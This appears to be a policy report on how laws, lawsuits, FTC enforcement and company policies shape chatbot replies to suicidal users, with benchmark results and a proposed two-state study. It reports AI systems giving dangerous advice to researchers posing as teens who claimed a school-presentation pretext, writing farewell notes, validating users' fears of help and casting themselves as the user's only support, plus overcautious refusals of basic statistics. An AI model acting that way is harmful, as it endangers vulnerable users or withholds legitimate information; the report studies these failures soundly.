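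Meta AI could respond very differently. Meta has published little about what its chatbot should tell a suicidal adult, but it announced in July that it was building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age who seem to be at imminent risk. It already does this for public and private posts on its social networks, and made more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in 2025. An adult who turned down the hotline might therefore be visited by police. Meta has not published how certain it must be of the risk, or whether a person will review each case first. Both details matter because of the risks that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, including police violence and forced hospital stays.

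Parts of these policies go beyond what any state's crisis-protocol law requires. No such law clearly requires a company to keep an adult talking, tell a friend or send help. Illinois has no crisis-protocol law, so any help a company gives an adult there is voluntary unless general negligence or product law requires it.

The policies also require less than state laws in some respects. From January, Oregon's law will require "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI only instructs its chatbot to stay and be supportive. California requires companies to report their referrals each year and lets injured users sue. None of the five companies offers users a right to compensation if it breaks its own policy.

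Whether Meta's policy or SB 1119 better protects a sixteen-year-old in California depends on the family. Meta's promise goes further in one respect, because it covers alerting a parent in unclear cases. SB 1119 will apply only when the operator finds a credible and imminent threat, and will let the operator offer a helpline connection instead. But SB 1119 does not allow a company to choose parental notice if this would put the child at risk of serious harm, and Meta mentions no such exception in its announcement. A teenager who is suicidal because of a violent parent would be safer under the California rule.

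### How a promise becomes binding

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers. It must show three things:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead people.
2. A reasonable customer would take it that way.
3. The point is important enough to affect what customers do.

The companies word their statements with FTC enforcement in mind. OpenAI says it "strives" to review a safety alert within an hour, so a single three-hour review would not make the statement false. But OpenAI also says that a trained person reviews every notification before it goes out, which is a plain factual claim, and Meta makes a similar claim about manual review. If either company replaced its reviewers with software and left the statement on its website, the FTC would have a strong case.

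The agency has already applied this law to exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A chatbot company that advertised "clinically safe" crisis support would face the same question about whether it had tested that claim. Outsiders can help gather the evidence. For example, Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested five therapy-themed characters on Character.AI. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, and the company faces heavy fines only if it breaks the order.

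In September 2025 the FTC also ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies test for harm, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* connects the FTC's and Congress's inquiries to testimony by parents. The FTC's inquiry is a study, so it cannot end in a penalty, but it can reveal whether a company's internal practice matches its public policy, which the agency would need to know before suing.

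State attorneys general enforce similar laws against deception. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to testing, outside audits and reporting. The letter is not legally binding, but the states can later hold a company to any commitment it makes in reply under these laws.

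California and Delaware had more power over OpenAI because the company needed their approval to restructure its business. Their attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the safety of young users in September 2025, and allowed the restructuring in October after the company signed agreements that included safety commitments. Few other companies will ever need such a major approval from a regulator.

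#### In a private lawsuit

Families can also use a company's policies in court. A jury may generally consider a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but breaking one is not automatically negligence, because that would leave a company with high standards worse off than one with none. The Raines argue that OpenAI's rules themselves made ChatGPT more dangerous. In its defense, OpenAI has pointed out that its terms of use forbid people to use ChatGPT for self-harm.

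A company is easier to sue over a specific promise than over a general rule. The app Yolo, which let teenagers receive anonymous messages, promised to reveal and ban users who harassed others. The family of a teenager who died by suicide after being harassed on the app alleged that Yolo ignored the messages his mother sent it after his death. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked the family's product liability claims but not their claim that Yolo broke its promise.

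OpenAI's Trusted Contact may be the closest chatbot equivalent. Someone who takes on the task of protecting another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if that person relied on them. If a user nominated a sister and therefore made no other arrangement, the user could argue that OpenAI owed the user a careful review. OpenAI would reply that it had warned users that no system is perfect. It is much harder to argue that anyone relied on a sentence in the Model Spec, because very few users have read it.

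### The cost of publishing detail

These rules penalise false statements much more than silence, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to publish less. OpenAI has published more detail than its competitors, and the Raines' lawyers could cite its old rules to criticise its new ones. A company that had published only a paragraph about "care and compassion" would have given them less evidence, at least until they obtained its internal documents.

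Saltz and Leibowicz report that "legal sensitivity" and competition limit what AI companies tell each other about suicide prevention. The effect could be serious if one company learns that a particular reply makes people less likely to seek help and does not tell the others.

Companies still have reasons to publish their safety policies despite the risk of lawsuits. Plaintiffs can demand a company's internal rules in a lawsuit whether or not it published them, and a company that refuses to describe its safeguards will have trouble selling to schools and clinics. OpenAI has kept publishing its Model Spec since the suits began. It no longer announces every update, but it still posts new versions where anyone can compare them.

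A law can also require a company to publish its protocol. In its protocol, Anthropic promises to prevent "the production of content" that promotes self-harm and describes its "evidence-based methods". Both phrases closely follow California's SB 243, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. The protocol is undated, but Anthropic very probably wrote it to satisfy that law. SB 243 doesn't specify how much detail a company must publish, and the protocol gives no error rates, thresholds or response times.

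### Are voluntary policies better than laws?

Companies can change voluntary policies quickly, which is an advantage over legislation. Meta took less than a year to go from blocking conversations about suicide with teenagers to telling its chatbot not to end them abruptly. If a legislature had written the first rule into law in 2025, Meta might still have to follow it. One California bill would have put a similar mistake into law. According to a California Assembly analysis, it required a chatbot to stop all replies after a user's second crisis message within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. A person who had just repeated that they wanted to die would have received no reply until the review was finished.

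Company policies can also cover things that are hard to define in a statute, such as hints, delusions and tone, and they apply to people whom no state law protects, including adults in Illinois and users abroad. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* warns that legal requirements in different places may contradict each other or lack evidence. A company can avoid that problem by applying one policy to everyone.

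The company's voluntary policies cover only its own products. OpenAI has released free safety policies that outside developers can apply to teenage users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers*, but no developer has to adopt them. The makers of small companion apps, whose products did worst in the tests by Brewster and colleagues, have the least reputation to protect and so may have the least reason to adopt such policies.

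The main weakness of voluntary policies is that a company can withdraw them as quickly as it adopts them. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He said it had since reduced the serious problems and would safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Before the change took effect, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether he was right.

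Safety can also conflict with revenue. A companion chatbot earns money when people keep talking, and the loneliest users may talk the most. OpenAI's instruction never to quit a conversation suits clinicians and also supports subscription sales, so it costs the company little. Ending open-ended chat for minors cost Character.AI more, but minors made up less than a tenth of its users. There is no comparable example of a company giving up a large share of its adult users' time for safety.

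Outside pressure explains much of what the companies have done, and OpenAI is fairly open about this. In March 2026, it explained that one of the Model Spec's three goals is to keep the company's "license to operate." A policy that exists partly to satisfy regulators and courts will probably last only as long as they keep paying attention. Such policies are therefore a poor argument against regulation, although companies often use them as one.

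A legislature could keep much of the flexibility by requiring each company to publish a crisis policy, follow it and give notice before weakening it. Utah already offers a legal defence to companies that do something similar. Both approaches share a flaw, because companies that must keep every promise will promise very little. The law would therefore need to list the questions every policy must answer, including what the chatbot does when a user refuses help, how quickly a person reviews a flag and who receives an alert. Companies could still choose their own answers, and anyone could compare them.

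## Measured behaviour before and after the rules

A law, lawsuit or company policy protects a suicidal user only if the chatbot answers differently because of it. To test whether it does, researchers usually write messages from an imaginary person in distress, send them to a chatbot many times and grade the replies. Clinicians often grade a sample, and a second language model grades the rest after researchers check that it mostly agrees with the clinicians. Companies can also sample real conversations, which outsiders rarely see.

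### What the companies report

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At ChatGPT's current size, that is about 1.35 million people. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and some people are in both groups. It warned that these estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

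OpenAI compared the August version of GPT-5 with the retrained October version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader checked the replies against the company's own rules, and the share that complied rose from 77% to 91%. On a similar set of conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the share rose from 27% to 92%.

Part of the larger increase may come from OpenAI building the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, but mostly in different ones. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's estimates from live use suggest that something like this happened with severe symptoms, because failures fell by 89% on the test but by 65% among real users. For suicide and self-harm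 the two figures are close, at 61% and 65%, so that improvement is probably real. OpenAI did not publish how often ChatGPT still fails in live use.

Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a clinician may still think a reply that follows OpenAI's rules is wrong.

Anthropic's tests found a small difference between two Claude models on single messages but a large one in longer conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly signalled risk, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. In longer conversations, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Opus 4.1 scored 56%. When Anthropic had each model take over real conversations that earlier Claude models had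 begun, sometimes badly, the scores were 91% for Opus 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1.

Developers publish a model's test results in a *system card*. In the 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model behaved appropriately in 60% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm when it had no system prompt, and in 94% when it had the prompt that Claude.ai uses. The margins of error are 14 and 7 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic updates its tests, and older models' scores shift when it does, so the 60% does not show a decline from Opus 4.5's 86%.

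In June 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by changing Claude.ai's system prompt. Companies that build products on Claude have to write their own system prompts.

The Fable 5.1 card also reports that the model still sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and made their bad experiences with crisis services sound slightly worse. Alice Carrier's mother alleges something similar about ChatGPT.

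### Graded questions and simulated teenagers

The best-known independent test predates all the chatbot laws. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues took 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had rated by how risky a direct answer would be. In October 2024, they asked three models each question 100 times, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*. No model directly answered any of the highest-risk questions, but HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reported that the models did not meaningfully distinguish between the middle risk levels.

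Refusing more often did not make a chatbot better. Gemini sometimes declined to give basic suicide statistics, and McBain said Google might have "gone overboard" in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). His co-author Ateev Mehrotra complained that chatbots mostly gave users a hotline number and left them to deal with the problem themselves.

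O'Brien and Ortutay also describe a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them, but gave dangerous advice when they said the information was for a presentation. It also wrote farewell letters for them. The group was looking for failures, so its test shows what a determined teenager could get from ChatGPT in mid-2025, but not how often teenagers got such responses. Stamatis and colleagues later put the Center's prompts and McBain's questions to the wellness app Ash. Failures were far more common on such tests than in Ash's real conversations.

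Other early results were worse. *InvisibleBench* (2025) cites a Stanford study by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots failed to respond safely to signs of crisis about 20% of the time, compared with 7% for human therapists. Digital Health Insights reports that the models also expressed stigma towards people with mental illness. The study included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly useful as a baseline.

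### Recognising danger and acting on it

Newer benchmarks grade what a chatbot does to help, as well as what it refuses. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation has its own list of things a good reply should do, each weighted from 1 to 20. A model's score is the weight it earns divided by the total. For example, a reply that misses only the first of four items weighted 20, 15, 10 and 5 scores 30 out of 50, or 60%.

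The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%, which is slightly inflated because they had the list when they wrote them. The median model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% on avoiding moralising, but only 46% on calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted for getting the user help. Most of those replies still offered some way to reach a human.

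Clinicians can agree on such grades if they have detailed criteria. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tested a benchmark called VERA-MH and measured their agreement at 0.77, where 1 is perfect. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label each turn of a conversation separately, the labels were too inconsistent to use, so the researchers could not tell at which point models start to go wrong.

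Chatbots may have more trouble with psychosis and mania, which most crisis-protocol laws leave out, than with suicide. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (2026) describes 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour was most common when the simulated user had psychosis or mania.

General medical benchmarks are little help in measuring how chatbots behave in a mental health crisis. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that only 109 of the questions it examined, less than 0.7%, involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and only 14 of those were in conversational tests.

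### Later replies and newer versions

The largest comparison of old and new models comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. However, most would still help write a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious. They sometimes did so in the same reply that urged the user to seek support, and a test that checks only for a hotline number would pass that reply.

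Newer models are less persistent in recommending outside help. In the refusal tests by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol still recommended it after all ten of the user's refusals in 55% of conversations, while its successor, GPT-6 Sol, did so in only 26%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes another GPT-6 model as responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk situations. Both findings could be right, because a model can give fewer dangerous replies and also give up sooner on directing the user to a person.

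Scores also depend on which replies the testers count. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped its referral almost immediately, but returned to it in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro returned to it in 1.3%. Across all the models, those that dropped the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Suicide prevention trainers teach volunteers to do the opposite, because the aim is to connect the person with someone else.

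DistressBench scores fell less with conversation length, from 74.2% on single messages to 68.5% on conversations, nearly all of which had only three user messages. The newer Muse Spark 1.3 scored lower than Muse Spark 1.2. In a separate set of 20 much longer conversations, testers tried to elicit violations from one model over about 40 exchanges and recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations.

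### The app and the programming interface

Most of these tests use the model's programming interface, which other companies use to build products on the model. Consumers mostly use the developer's own app, which may add safeguards. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (March 2026) put McBain's 30 questions to five models through both interfaces and apps, and collected 30,000 replies.

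The models directly answered 24.8% of the highest-risk questions through the interface and 4.6% in the apps. Claude answered 48% through the interface and none in the app, which accounts for much of the gap. ChatGPT instead answered more in the app (6%) than through the interface (less than 1%).

This measure has a serious weakness because it counts all direct answers the same way. When a user mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered all 100 times through the interface and deflected all 100 times in its app. Clinicians want good advice in that situation, so a lower rate of direct answers can mean a worse chatbot.

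Tests through the interface therefore cannot show whether a consumer app complies with a crisis-protocol law. They reveal more about small companion apps, whose makers may add few safeguards to the model they rent. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review, cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services.

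### What happens to the user

None of these scores measures whether anyone was safer afterwards. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call a crisis line they see while searching online about suicide, but nobody has published a comparable figure for chatbots. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns from real conversations and found that GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika asked questions and stayed present. It is hard to say which response was better without knowing what those users did next.

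A large company could fairly easily test whether asking users what is stopping them from contacting a crisis line leads more of them to contact one than a plain referral does. If 20% do so after a plain referral, detecting a rise to 22% would take roughly 6,500 people in each group. By OpenAI's estimates, far more people than that show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT every day. The experiment would need consent and ethical review, and contacting a crisis line is only a step towards safety, but the result would be more useful than another score from tests on simulated users.

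### Product changes beside outside events

The table sets the main product changes beside lawsuits, laws, FDA steps and news coverage.

| Date | Product change | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Illinois's ban takes effect; the Raines sue on the 26th, and news reports that day cover McBain's study too |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds routing and parental controls | The FTC questions seven companies |
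| October 2025 | OpenAI releases the retrained GPT-5 on the 3rd; Character.AI announces its ban for minors | California enacts SB 243 |
| November 2025 | Character.AI's ban takes effect | New York's law takes effect on the 5th; the FDA's advisers meet on the 6th; seven more suits against OpenAI |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | SB 243 takes effect; the FDA revises its wellness guidance |
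| February to May 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o and adds Trusted Contact; Google adds its crisis card | A suit over Gemini; verdicts against social media companies; Pennsylvania sues Character.AI |
| June to August 2026 | Anthropic changes Claude.ai's prompt; Meta alerts parents | Florida sues OpenAI; the FDA publishes its discussion paper; Axios covers Transluce's results |

Every product change followed some outside event within weeks, but this is weak evidence that the events caused the changes, because outside events happened almost every month. For example, Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* discusses the model's higher self-harm scores alongside a wrongful death suit, but doesn't show that the suit led to the higher scores.

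The retrained GPT-5 is the most important case because its scores improved so much. OpenAI released it about five weeks after the Raines sued. But by 2 September, one week after the suit, Axios had reported that OpenAI had a network of more than 90 physicians in 30 countries to advise on such work. OpenAI could hardly have recruited them in a week, so it had probably begun before the suit, though the suit may have made it work faster or release more.

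The order of events also gives little evidence that the crisis-protocol laws caused the change. OpenAI released the model a month before New York's law took effect, and that law probably does not cover ChatGPT. But companies prepare for laws in advance, so an early change does not rule out a legal cause.

### The evidence for each lever

The claim that a rule changed a chatbot's behaviour would have support if the change came after the rule, the company gave the rule as its reason, or the product changed only where the rule applies.

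| Lever | Best evidence of an effect | Main rival explanation or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI therapy bans | Ash blocked users in Illinois and blamed the law | The ban changed who could use Ash, not how it replied |
| Crisis-protocol laws | Anthropic's published protocol repeats phrases from SB 243 | Publishing a protocol need not change replies |
| FDA device rules | Woebot's founder blamed the FDA's requirements for its closure | Free assistants were taking its market |
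| Malpractice | No product change that anyone has traced to it | Clinics' contracts are private |
| Product liability | OpenAI published safeguard plans the day the Raines sued | Work already under way; regulators; news coverage |
| Reimbursement | Limbic built its service around Medicare's payment scheme | The FDA's pilot also requires a supervising clinician |
| Voluntary policies | Claude scores 60% without Claude.ai's prompt and 94% with it | The scores do not show why Anthropic wrote the prompt |

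Only Ash's withdrawal from Illinois has all three kinds of evidence. The claim that the rules caused it is strong, but nobody has measured what Ash's users in Illinois did instead.

Anthropic's comparison comes closest to an experiment on the replies themselves, because it tested the same model with and without the prompt. It shows that a company's decision can greatly change how a chatbot responds in a crisis. A lawsuit, a law or the staff's own concern could have led to that decision.

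A company's stated reasons for changing its product may understate or overstate the effect of a law or lawsuit. A company defending a lawsuit has good reason not to credit the suit for improvements to its product, since that could sound like an admission. OpenAI's silence about the Raines is therefore weak evidence that their suit had no effect. Ash's maker opposed the Illinois law, so it had a strong reason to blame it.

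The crisis-protocol laws should have changed the behaviour of companion chatbots most. They did badly when Brewster and colleagues tested them in early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated those tests since New York's and California's laws took effect. Repeating them would be cheap, and a large improvement would at least be consistent with the laws having worked.

### A test across two states

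Through the programming interface, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered none of McBain's highest-risk questions in October 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 48% of them in March 2026, after New York's and California's laws had taken effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would misleadingly suggest that the laws made Claude more dangerous. The laws apply to companion products, not to the interface. Anthropic had also replaced the model, and the teams that ran the two tests may have graded replies differently.

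A better test would compare a state that gets a new law with one that does not. Oregon's "additional intervention" rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has no such law. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Open matching adult accounts in both states, with local internet connections and phone numbers, on several companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants.
2. In December, run identical scripts in the apps, at the same times of day. The user says they are suicidal, declines a crisis line and repeats the statement.
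3. Record whether the chatbot then does anything more to get the user help.
4. Repeat the test in February with new accounts.
5. Subtract the change in Illinois from the change in Oregon.

The subtraction removes anything that affects both states equally, such as a new model or a nationwide news story. It also removes the effect of Illinois's AI therapy ban, if the ban affects the chatbot the same way in both months. The following numbers are invented and show the share of conversations in which the chatbot does something more.

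| What really happened | Oregon | Illinois | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company changed Oregon accounts because of the law, and a new model helped slightly everywhere | 40% to 70% | 40% to 45% | 25 points |
| The company changed the product nationwide because of the law | 40% to 70% | 40% to 70% | 0 |
| A new model helped everywhere and the law did nothing | 40% to 70% | 40% to 70% | 0 |

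With 400 conversations in each state in each month, the standard error of the estimate is at most √(4 × 0.25 ÷ 400), or 5 percentage points, so an effect of 25 points would be easy to detect. But the estimate covers only one product, so the researcher would learn more about the law by testing more products than by running more conversations on the same one.

The main difficulty is that developers often prefer one version of a product for the whole country. If Oregon's law led a company to improve its chatbot everywhere, the test would show no difference between Oregon and other states, so finding no difference would not mean that the law had failed.

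Other comparisons could help to separate these explanations. A researcher could run the scripts every week and see whether behaviour changes when the law takes effect or when the company releases a new model. The researcher could also test the same model through the programming interface, because a better model should improve both versions, while a notice added to comply with the law would appear only in the app. If a company improved its companion chatbot but not a work assistant that the law does not cover, that would suggest that the law was the reason. Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on the same day, so these comparisons might not show which law led to a change, but internal documents from a lawsuit might.

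No published study appears to have run this test. Nepal and colleagues sent all their messages from Virginia, which has none of the twelve companion chatbot laws, and received a referral in every conversation. This suggests that a company's model can give referrals without such a law in the user's own state, though laws elsewhere may have influenced the results.

A convincing test script could take a human reviewer's time away from a real case, and a company that contacts emergency services might send police to the researcher's address. Researchers could leave trusted contacts unset and avoid products that call emergency services, but they couldn't then test the responses that involve other people.
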